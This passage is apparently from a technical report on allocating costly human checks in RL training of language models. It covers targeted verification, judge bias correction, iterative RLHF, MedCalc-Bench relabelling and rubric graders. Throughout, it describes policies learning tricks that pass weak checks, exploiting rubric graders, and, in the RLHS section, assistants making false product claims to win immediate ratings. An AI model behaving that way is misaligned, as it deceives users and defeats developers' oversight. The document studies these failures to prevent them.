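The method of Moya and colleagues did not itself transfer well to this task. Li and colleagues report that the original version ruined the model within one training step. An adapted version left accepted errors at 65% with the projection and 15% without it. These results don't refute the method, because they come from single runs and the adaptation gives up the original guarantees, but they make it risky to rely on the digit result for a larger model.

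### Checking everything, and the price of reweighting

The table shows how much weighting by 1/ρ reduced accuracy on Countdown-Code problems not used in training, with targeted checks on 28% of accepted answers as the reference. The last method had one run, and the others had three.

| Method | Accuracy compared with targeted checks | Checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| Every accepted answer checked | 2.2 points lower to 2.1 higher | about 5,000 |
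| Random single answers, weighted by 1/ρ | 6.1 to 11.8 points lower | about 1,300 |
| Random groups, weighted by 1/ρ | 8.0 to 11.5 points lower | about 1,430 in one run |
| Weighted groups, more checks where few answers pass | 1.2 points lower | about 1,500 |

The targeted runs used about 1,400 checks, which comes to $280,000 at the company's prices. Checking every accepted answer comes to $1 million, with little or no difference in accuracy.

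Answers that the weighted methods left unfinished at the length limit explain little of the gap. When Li and colleagues let the model finish 1,779 answers from the runs that checked single answers, only nine became correct. The update that the weighted methods aim for can't be the cause either, because checking everything aims for the same update and did well. The remaining explanations are the noise in the estimate and the way the methods distributed their checks. Targeting makes the update biased but less noisy, and that trade-off worked better here.

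The last row suggests that reweighting and targeting can work together, but its number of checks is misleadingly low. Li and colleagues first checked all 5,250 accepted answers in a separate sample to decide how to distribute the checks, and they did not count this first round towards the training budget.

### An opposite recommendation from Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman

The method of weighting whole groups comes from a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, *Audit the group, not the patch* (October 2026). The post is about coding agents, for which running the full tests on every attempt is expensive. According to Li and colleagues, it recommends checking groups with more accepted answers first, whereas they recommend starting with groups that have fewer.

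The two studies have different aims. Sakib and colleagues wanted the most accurate estimate of the training signal that the full tests would give, so they chose groups to reduce the estimate's variance. They worked with a fixed set of attempts and trained no model. A group with more accepted answers has more verdicts that the full tests could overturn, which may be why such groups deserved priority in their data. Li and colleagues wanted to stop a model from learning the trick, so they checked where an uncaught error gains the most.

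The difference in aims may be only part of the explanation. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues distributed checks to reduce variance, and their distribution also favoured groups with few accepted answers. The best order for reducing variance therefore seems to depend on the data. No experiment has compared the two orders by training models on the coding tasks that Sakib and colleagues studied.

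### Predicting the value of a check

Counting accepted answers gives only a crude estimate of a check's value. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARE, a method that trains a predictor to estimate it. The approval signal is the model's own majority vote. The model answers a mathematics question several times, and training rewards the most common answer. This works for a while, but training also reinforces wrong majority answers, and accuracy eventually collapses. Each check reveals the true answer to one question, and the budget covers 20% of the questions.

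They measure the value of a check by how much it would change the advantages in the group:

s = ‖A − Ã‖

A is the list of advantages under the true answer, Ã is the list under the majority answer, and the bars denote the ordinary distance between them. If the majority is right, s is 0. Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result. Then s is 2.6 if none of the other three is right and 4.6 if one of them is. The check is worth more in the second case because it identifies a correct answer for training to reinforce.

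Calculating s requires the true answer, so CARE estimates it instead. It uses two small classifiers, which take easily obtained information such as the length of the answers, how far they agree and the model's internal activity. The first classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, and CARE keeps, without checking, the questions where it is most likely to be right. The second estimates s for the rest. CARE gets true answers for the questions with the highest estimates and drops the others from training.

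The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size (parameters) | No true answers | Random 20% | CARE, 20% | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Providing true answers to a random fifth of the questions barely helped, while CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between training with no true answers and training with all of them. Part of CARE's advantage comes from discarding some of the data. The random method kept training on majority answers to the unchecked questions, including wrong ones, and it did better when Wang and colleagues dropped those questions. How CARE chose questions still mattered, because it did worse when they replaced its second classifier with a random choice.

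In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues tried choosing groups by the true value of s, which they could calculate because they had every label. This matched their own method's results with 648 checks instead of 1,403, mainly because it skipped groups whose accepted answers were all correct. A good predictor could avoid up to half of the checks in that task. The company would have to train its predictor on the few answers its engineers had already checked, and hardly any of those would be errors.

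### Limits of the evidence

Li and colleagues recorded their comparisons and decision rules before the runs, so they are less likely to have picked favourable results afterwards. But the evidence covers only two programming tasks, models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and 40 training steps. Nobody knows whether the errors would return in longer training or how a more capable model would respond. As in the digit task, one dominant trick was already common when the checks began.

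The check was also easy enough to run that Li and colleagues could use it on every program to measure their results, so the budget was a limit they chose for the experiment. They assumed that the check was always right. If it missed some kinds of error, the penalties would push the model towards those errors, and targeting the checks would not prevent this.

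## Correcting a cheap judge with a few human labels

Li and colleagues used each check to change how training treated one answer or one group of answers. A company can also use checks to measure its cheap judge's average error, then subtract that error from the judge's scores for unchecked answers. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. The judge can be a language model, a reward model or a hurried rater, as long as it is cheap enough to score every answer.

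### Measuring the judge's bias

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared several ways of estimating an average, such as the share of answers that are correct. In the prediction-powered method, the judge scores N answers, and both the judge and a human score another n. If f is the judge's score and y the human's, each either 0 or 1, the estimate is

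θ̂ = (mean of f over the N answers) − (mean of f − y over the n answers)

Suppose the company's judge approves 90% of 9,800 answers. Engineers check 200 others, chosen at random, and find four wrong answers that the judge approved. They agree with the judge on the rest. The judge's measured bias is 4/200, or two percentage points, so the company estimates that 88% of answers are correct.

Let p be the judge's approval rate, θ the true share of correct answers, and d the share of answers on which judge and engineers disagree. The variance of the estimate is

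p(1 − p)/N + [d − (p − θ)²]/n

With p at 0.9, θ at 0.882 and d at 0.018, the standard error is about 1.0 percentage point. The engineers' 200 verdicts alone would give a standard error of 2.3 points, and the engineers would have to check about 1,070 answers to match the combined estimate's precision. At $200 a check, that would cost $213,000 instead of $40,000.

The second term limits what more cheap scores can add. If the judge scored another million answers, the standard error would fall only from 0.99 to 0.94 points. A poor judge can even make the estimate worse. If it disagrees with the engineers on 30% of answers, equally often in each direction, the second term is 0.30/n, whereas the variance from human labels alone is never above 0.25/n. Chen and colleagues therefore also describe a version with an adjustable weight λ on the judge:

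θ̂ = (mean of y over n) + λ · [(mean of f over N) − (mean of f over n)]

The bracket averages zero, so any fixed λ gives an estimate that is right on average. The company ignores the judge when λ is 0 and uses the first formula when λ is 1. In the example, the best value is 0.96.

The variance also determines how to divide a budget between many cheap scores and a few reliable ones. Suppose generating and scoring an answer costs four cents. The estimate is then most precise with about 160 judged answers for every human check, and 97% of the money goes to the human checks. With a worse judge, the best ratio would have fewer judged answers per human check.

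### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the same idea to training, where the quantity to estimate is a gradient. Each update uses three of them. Let g_H be the gradient from n human labels, g_J the gradient from the judge's labels on the same n examples, and G_J the gradient from the judge's labels on N other examples. The method combines them as

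ĝ = g_J + a · (g_H − g_J) + b · (G_J − g_J)

The weight a determines how much of the human correction to apply. The update keeps a bias of (1 − a)B, where B is the size of the judge's bias, the distance between the judge's average gradient and the true one. The weight b affects only the noise, because G_J and g_J have the same average.

Earlier prediction-powered methods set a to 1, which removes the bias. Frankel and colleagues prove that the variance of such an update can't fall below S/n, however many judge labels the developers add. S is the variance of the human gradient for one example, minus the part that the judge's gradient predicts. Frankel and colleagues also cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of ground-truth labels an unbiased correction needs.

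With a very large number of judge labels and the best choice of b, the expected squared error of the update is

(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n

The first term is the remaining bias and the second is the noise from the human labels. Their sum is smallest when

a* = B² / (B² + S/n)

The table assumes that B² is 0.04 and S is 1.

| Human labels (n) | Best weight a* | Judge's bias left in the update | Squared error with a = 1 | Squared error with a* |
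|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 86% | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 6% | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |

Using only the judge's labels, which are many but poor, would give an error of 0.04 in every row. That is lower than the unbiased correction's error when n is below 25 and higher when n is above 25. The weighted combination has a lower error than either, but with 400 human labels it hardly improves on the unbiased correction.

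Here n is the number of labels used for one update, which may be a small fraction of all the labels the developers have. The developers don't know B or S, so ABC-Align adjusts the weights during training based on observed disagreements between human and judge.

### Results for reward models and policies

Frankel and colleagues compared ABC-Align with training on human labels alone, with pooling human and judge labels without correction, and with an unbiased correction. For the reward model, they trained the final scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 80,000 pairs of answers with recorded preferences. They kept a small share of these preferences as human labels and imitated a judge on the remaining pairs by flipping some of the preferences at random.

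They also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table gives the share of new pairs on which the trained model agreed with the recorded preference. The label counts are approximate and calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Model and share of judge labels flipped | Human labels | Human labels alone | Pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
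|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 20% | 1% (under 800) | 64% | below 70% | 70% | 77% |
| DPO policy, 10% | 5% (3,000) | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| DPO policy, 10% | 30% (17,000) | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

In the third experiment, a Llama model learned school mathematics with GRPO. An answer key scored 5% to 30% of the prompts and a reward model scored the rest. Accuracy on new problems rose from 72.1% with the fewest checked prompts to 75.2% with the most, 1.5 to 2 points above the unbiased correction. The expensive labels measured correctness in this experiment but only approval in the other two.

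Random flips are also easier to correct than systematic errors, so Frankel and colleagues ran another test using smaller reward models as judges. These judges' mistakes mostly involved features such as length and formatting. The human labels covered 5% of the pairs.

| Judge's agreement with the recorded preferences | Human labels alone | Pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
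| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align won in every row, which is better evidence for the company's purposes than the random flips. The last row is puzzling because its judge was a scoring layer with random parameters, which should contain almost no information about what people prefer, yet ABC-Align still gained five points over human labels alone. Some of its advantage may therefore come from smoother updates rather than information from the judge. The absolute scores also need some caution, because ABC-Align reached only about 68% in a test of fixed weights, although it had more human labels and fewer flipped judge labels than in the run that reached 77%.

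### When the remaining bias matters more than the noise

The formula for a* gives human labels the least weight when they are scarcest. This weighting minimizes the error of a single update, but over many updates the policy moves towards whatever the reward overrates. So it seems that the estimator with the least error per update could leave in place the bias that the policy will exploit. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these experiments tests it directly.

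In the row with 25 human labels, setting a to 0.5 gives each update a bias of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the bias points in the same direction every time and the company collects fresh labels for each update, then over 100 updates the bias adds up to 10, while the noise partly cancels and adds up to only about 1. An unbiased correction would have twice the noise in each update but a total error of only about 2.

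The comparison reverses if the company has only 25 labels and reuses them. Their noise is the same in every update, so it adds up just as the bias does. The unbiased correction ends with an error of about 20, compared with 14 for the weighted one. Which estimator is better therefore depends on whether new labels keep arriving, and the error of a single update isn't enough to determine it.

Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to converge to the true optimum if the judge's bias persists. They describe an extension that keeps a running average of the judge's measured bias and uses it to subtract the bias that the main method fails to remove. Because the average draws on many batches, it addresses the accumulation problem, provided that the bias changes slowly enough for the average to track it.

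The bias is hard to measure when errors are rare. In the GRPO version, the method splits the human-checked prompts into two halves, measures the disagreement between the two reward sources in each, and multiplies the results to estimate B². Suppose the judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts, each update uses 24 checked prompts, and 2% of prompts expose an error that the judge accepted. There is a 62% chance that none of the 24 prompts exposes such an error, and a 30% chance that exactly one does. If only one does, the other half shows no disagreement, so the estimate of B² and a* are both zero, and the update ignores the error. At these rates, more than nine updates in ten would contain no human correction.

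The GRPO experiment is the main evidence against this worry, because the biased method scored best even though the policy was changing. But the judge's noise level was fixed, and there was no known trick for the policy to discover and repeat. The targeted checks of Li and colleagues were also biased and did well on tasks with such a trick. However, their bias worked against accepted errors, whereas a low a* leaves the judge's preference for the error in place.

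### Choosing which comparisons the judge should score

Suppose the company's judge tends to score long answers higher. If the better answer is also the longer one in every pair, the judge's verdicts can't show whether it is responding to quality or length. Pairs where the shorter answer is better would be much more informative.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, turn this into a method for choosing pairs. A human prefers the first answer with log odds X · θ, where X lists how the two answers differ and θ is the human reward to learn. The judge's log odds are X · θ + W · u, where W describes features that may mislead it and u says how much they do. The information that the judge's verdicts provide about θ is

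A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

A is the information a set of pairs would provide if u were already known, D is the information it provides about u, and C is the overlap between the two. When each is a single number, the information left after subtracting the overlap is A − C²/D. A set with A = 10, D = 8 and C = 8 leaves 10 − 64/8 = 2, while a set with A = 7, D = 8 and C = 2 leaves 7 − 4/8 = 6.5, even though its A is lower. Du and colleagues choose the set with the most information after this subtraction, giving extra weight to the aspects of the reward that affect the policy most.

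The method selects what the judge scores, and the human-labelled pairs are a separate sample. Du and colleagues tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They used 17 language models as judges, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge verdicts. Regret in the table measures how far the resulting policy was from one based on a much larger set of human labels.

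| Data added to a common starting estimate | Regret (thousandths) | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Human labels alone | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human labels and judge verdicts on random pairs | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same, with pairs chosen as if u were known | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Same, with pairs chosen by the full method | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The full method reduced regret by 29% compared with the version that ignored the overlap, but agreement with human choices barely changed. Using only a few human labels made the reward model worse than its starting point, probably because so few labels are noisy. Most of the improvement came from adding the judge, and careful selection helped less as the number of judge verdicts grew.

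The approach also requires knowing how the judge tends to go wrong. Du and colleagues learned this from 8,575 earlier pairs with both human and judge preferences, which they did not count in the budgets. At the price of an engineer's check, labeling that many pairs would cost the company $1.7 million. In a simulation, the full method did worse than the simpler selection when the earlier sample was a quarter the size of the new one, and better when it was twice the size.

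### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

A measurement of the judge's bias applies to the answers the policy was producing at the time. Suppose training raises the approval rate from 90% to 95% while the share of correct answers rises only from 88% to 89%. A company that still subtracts the old two-point bias will report 93% instead of 89%. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) similarly explains that a reward model trained on old outputs becomes inaccurate when the policy starts producing different ones.

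The usual response is *iterative RLHF*, which retrains the reward model in rounds on the policy's current outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) defines a stable reward model as one that stays the same when developers optimize a policy against it and retrain it on the results. Repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge steadily to a stable reward model, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy.

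Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining the reward model can also reinforce the errors it is meant to remove. They model the process as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the designer of the reward model moves first, and the policy responds by exploiting flaws in the reward. Gauthier and colleagues have the policy move first, because its outputs become the data the reward model is next trained on.

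An ordinary policy update ignores this influence on future rewards. If the reward model overrates an answer and the new label is accurate, training on that label will lower its score. A policy that took this into account would already value the answer less. In the practical form of their correction, the policy pursues

r − γ(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where r is the current score, U is the true value, ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on the answer would change its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ‖∇r‖² is 0.6. A persuasive wrong answer with a score of 0.9 and a true value of 0.4 then counts as 0.6, while a good answer whose score and true value are both 0.8 still counts as 0.8. The policy now prefers the good one.

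Gauthier and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the true value was known. In each of 4,000 rounds, the reward model received five new outputs with accurate values and trained on the latest 50. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the best output and then drifted away, whereas the corrected policy reached it. The failure was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values. Accurate new labels are therefore not always enough, because such a model may be unable to fit them without becoming wrong elsewhere.

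The correction in this simulation used the true value U, which developers usually don't have. Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that estimates the error from the reward model's last update. They treat a recent drop in an answer's score as a sign that the score is still too high.

The experiments compared both versions with ordinary iterative RLHF on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A frozen model of the same size supplied the preferences used as ground truth, and another language model judged the trained models' answers to 817 questions designed to test truthfulness. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences won 63% of its comparisons with ordinary training. The version that estimated the error won 55% and tied on nearly half the questions.

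These results are only a proof of concept, since no human supplied or judged any of the preferences. The stronger version also used the ground truth far more heavily than a company with few checks could. It needed 4,000 preferences, one for each of eight candidate answers in each of 500 rounds, in addition to those used to retrain the reward model. At $200 each, those 4,000 would cost $800,000.

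## Expert review and cheap graders in medicine

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) relies on people, in this case physicians, for some of its ground truth, unlike the work of Gauthier and colleagues. It re-examines MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 patient notes, each paired with a question whose answer is a medical score, such as the patient's risk of stroke. Developers use the benchmark to test models, and to train them by rewarding answers that match its labels. Approval here means matching the label, whether or not the label is right.

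MedCalc-Bench used the language model GPT-3.5 to match notes with 55 medical calculators and GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts. Scripts then computed the scores. In one case, GPT-4 apparently mistook the patient's haemoglobin for albumin, another blood protein, and the script produced a precise but meaningless score. The note didn't report albumin at all, so the right answer was that the score couldn't be calculated.

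### Finding the suspect labels

Ye and colleagues first had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, audit the 1,047 test labels. They gave it each note, its label and the record of how GPT-4 and the script had produced the label, and let it look up scoring rules on the web. The model audited each label five times, and the researchers flagged 279 labels (26.6%) as likely errors because at least four audits rejected them. A physician examined seven of the flagged labels and agreed with the model's objection every time.

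The researchers then had the same model recalculate every score without seeing the old label. They accepted a new label if at least four of five attempts agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. The model could also answer "unknown". This produced new labels for 887 cases, of which 220 differed from the old label by more than 5% and 66 were "unknown". These 286 disputed cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

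Three physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the disputed cases, one physician per case. Their answers agreed with the old label in 10 cases and the new one in 37. Where both answers were numbers, the average percentage error fell from 72.7% for the old labels to 20.1% for the new.

Ye and colleagues don't say how many hours this took, only that labelling the rest of the test set would have required about ten times more clinician time than they had. At the company's price of $200 a check, the 50 reviews would cost $10,000 and the full test set about $209,000.

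### How 50 reviews can affect thousands of labels

Reviewing only disputed cases made each review more informative. A random sample of 50 labels would have included about 14 disputed ones, and at the rates above, the physicians would have found about 11 of those wrong. They found 40 wrong labels in the disputed sample.

The physicians' verdicts save more work when they are used to compare two complete sets of labels, because correcting 50 labels improves only those 50. A result of 37 to 10 is clear enough to justify replacing the whole set, including thousands of training labels that no physician had read.

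Reviewing one label can also reveal an error that affects others. When a new label disagreed with the physician's answer, Ye and colleagues read the model's reasoning. If the model had consistently misapplied a scoring rule, they revised other labels for the same calculator.

Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, relied heavily on language models to check the benchmark's scripts and found over 20 errors. In an index that summarizes a patient's illnesses, one misspelled name removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. A policy trained on those labels would learn to ignore liver disease, but correcting the spelling repairs all of those labels.

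### The same training with two sets of labels

To see how much the labels matter in training, Ye and colleagues trained with GRPO two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Both copies saw the same 4,593 notes in the same order with the same settings. The only difference was whether the reward came from the original labels or the recomputed ones.

| Answers used for testing | Trained on original labels | Trained on recomputed labels |
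|---|---|---|
| Physicians' answers, 50 cases | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| Recomputed labels, 887 cases | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The 13.5-percentage-point difference on the physicians' answers is the better evidence, because those answers didn't come from the model that recomputed the labels. But it probably overstates the benefit for a typical case, since all 50 cases came from the disputed group, and it amounts to only about seven cases. The reported confidence intervals, about 1.5 points either side, seem to reflect variation between checkpoints, not the small number of cases.

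On the larger test, the answer key favours the model trained on recomputed labels. Some of that model's lead may also come from learning when not to answer. "Unknown" is the right answer in 7.4% of those cases, and training on the original labels never rewarded it. On three other sets of medical questions, the model's lead was only about one point.

Training on the original labels still helped. Both copies started at 28% when scored against the physicians' answers, so even the copy trained on the worse labels gained about ten points. Some of the skills that earned reward on correctly labelled notes must have carried over to the disputed ones.

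### Where the recomputed labels can still be wrong

The physicians disagreed with 13 of the 50 recomputed labels. If those 50 are typical of disputed cases, and the training notes resemble the test notes, then about 8% of the recomputed training labels, or nearly 400, were still wrong. That estimate assumes that a label is right whenever the old and new versions agree. Both models could misread a note in the same way, but none of the 50 reviews covered a case where the two versions agreed. For another $10,000, physicians could have checked 50 random cases of agreement. If they had found no errors, the error rate among those cases would probably be below 6%.

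Repeating the calculation five times removes only random mistakes. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, at least four of the five will be wrong in just 0.7% of cases. But if the model misapplies a scoring rule, all five attempts can make the same mistake, and their agreement makes the wrong label look reliable. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which arises because all five attempts used the same model and instructions.

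The physicians' answers have limits too. Some notes cover weeks of treatment, but the question doesn't specify which day to score. Guidelines also change the correct answer over time. For daily methadone doses above 60 mg, the factor for converting to a morphine equivalent was 12 in older US guidance and is now 4.7, so an 80 mg dose counts as either 960 mg or 376 mg, depending on the guidance used. Because each case had only one physician, the study can't show how often a second would have chosen a different answer.

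### Grading open-ended answers with rubrics

Developers can write down the right medical score before training starts, but they can't do this for a question such as what to do about chest pain, which has many good answers. One common approach is to write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to that prompt. A language model, the *grader*, decides which criteria an answer meets. Let w be a criterion's weight, and let g be 1 if the grader credits it and 0 otherwise. When all weights are positive, the reward is

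R = Σ w · g / Σ w

Suppose the criteria are to recommend emergency care (weight 5), explain which symptoms make the case urgent (3) and ask about current medicines (2). If the grader credits the first two, the reward is 0.8. If the answer never explained which symptoms made the case urgent, a better grader would give it 0.5.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a policy trains against such a grader. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. The grader was either the weak but cheap GPT-4o-mini or the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regularly graded answers to 300 test prompts in each subject using the same rubrics, but its grades were never part of the reward.

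### The exploitation rate

To find out what training was teaching the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the grader credited at one checkpoint but had not credited 25 training steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

E = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%.

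| Grader and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | stayed at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | stayed at 19–28% |

The stronger grader greatly reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. Using a larger policy didn't prevent exploitation of the weak grader. With 14 or 32 billion parameters, the policy's exploitation rate in medicine still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

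The increase in the rate is more informative than its starting level, because a fallible grader would wrongly credit some criteria in each new set of answers even if the policy learned nothing. The increase also shows that testing a grader before training isn't enough. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria when it graded the untrained policy's answers, but by the end of training the panel was rejecting about two thirds of the grader's new credits.

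With GPT-4o-mini as grader, the training reward kept rising until the last checkpoint or close to it, but the panel's scores levelled off and then slipped. The table also gives results on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The maximum score is 1 throughout.

| Training step | Panel, medicine, weak grader | Panel, science, weak grader | HealthBench, weak grader | HealthBench, strong grader |
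|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.353 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak grader improved by the panel's standards and kept most of that improvement. After step 200, it lost about a fifth of its gain on HealthBench. Further training increased the weak grader's approval but did not improve the answers.

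Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug without explaining its risk. In the others, it credited something the answer only implied or accepted a claim that was only on the right topic. The strong grader made about one seventh as many mistakes, but the types occurred in nearly the same proportions. These errors are systematic, so a policy can learn to exploit them under either grader.

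### How far to trust the panel

The panel is a better reference than the weak grader, but it isn't ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. Their score gives passed and failed criteria equal weight, and 100 means perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

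By this measure, the strong grader was about as good as the panel. When the two disagree, there is little reason to assume the panel is right, so some of the remaining 15% to 28% may be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, but that is true only if those rejections are correct. The evidence of growing exploitation under the weak grader is stronger, because the HealthBench results also worsened. Still, the experts judged answers from older GPT-4 models, not from policies that had learned to exploit a grader.

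### When the rubric is incomplete

A grader can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the same model before training. The panel models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but chose the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

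About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00. The rubrics' emphasis on inclusion is a plausible explanation for the fall in correctness, but the researchers didn't test this by changing the rubrics.

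This also weakens the HealthBench evidence for the strong grader, because HealthBench scores answers by rubric. Without a rubric, the panel models rated the trained policy's answers to HealthBench questions slightly lower overall than the untrained policy's.

### Repairing labels or policing the policy

When the right answer doesn't depend on what the policy writes, checks should go to repairing labels before training. A correct stroke-risk score remains correct throughout training, and the policy can do little to make a wrong number match it. Repairing a label can also correct many rewards, whereas checking one of the policy's answers corrects only one. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, each label was used to grade about 130 answers, assuming each training step used one batch.

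For open-ended answers, repairing the grader before training can't be enough, because the policy learns during training which answers the grader misjudges. Someone has to check new answers as the policy changes. Detecting a large problem need not take many checks. If physicians' verdicts matched the panel's, judging about 57 newly credited medical criteria near the start of training and 57 near the end would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 39% to 65%. For the smaller rise in science, experts would need to judge about 230 each time.

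Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that could help developers decide when to make these checks. They had the policy write answers when given the rubric, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This difference shrank during training, and in the main runs it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Developers could easily track it and call in experts when it stops shrinking.

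Rubrics are worth repairing before training because each one graded 80 answers in these runs. A physician could add penalties for false claims and unnecessary length. The physician should also judge some whole answers without the rubric during training, because a check that follows the rubric can't find problems the rubric leaves out.

Neither study tested this combination. The physicians in the MedCalc-Bench study never corrected a policy's answers during training, and the panel's verdicts never changed the reward. For the company, whose technical answers are mostly open-ended, the results favour repairing any answer keys and rubrics it reuses, then using most of its remaining checks on answers the policy produces during training.

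## Delayed outcomes and real-world results as the check

A physician or engineer who reviews an answer has to judge whether it would work. The company can also test it by running the answer's commands on a spare server, or by waiting a month to see whether the customer reports the same fault again. A persuasive explanation doesn't help a wrong answer pass either check. However, a spare server reproduces only part of a customer's system, and whether the fault is reported again depends on much besides the answer.

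### Advice that pleases now and disappoints later

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on two kinds of feedback. The assistant sees the prices and features of three products. A customer who needs a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, has to ask the assistant about it, then buys one product or none. With *immediate feedback*, as in ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation straight away. With *hindsight feedback*, the customer rates it after learning whether the product has the feature.

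An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, which the assistant's claims shape. Suppose a suitable product is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A television has a 10% chance of being suitable, but the assistant persuades the customer that the chance is 90%. The customer expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the purchase is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. Given an honest answer, the customer would have bought nothing. The false claim therefore scores 0.8 higher than the honest answer on immediate feedback, but on average 0.8 lower on hindsight feedback.

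Liang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to simulate the customers and the outcomes, and trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 of its comparisons. They scored true utility as −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable product, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price that would have met the customer's need divided by the price paid. In one experiment, training on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback produced a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true utility of +0.18.

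They then tested two assistants on 200 people.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the product | 64% | 23% |

A seller that collected ratings only at the end of the conversation would have no reason to prefer the assistant trained on hindsight feedback. Training on hindsight feedback also helped outside shopping. On a separate set of tests for invented facts, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback.

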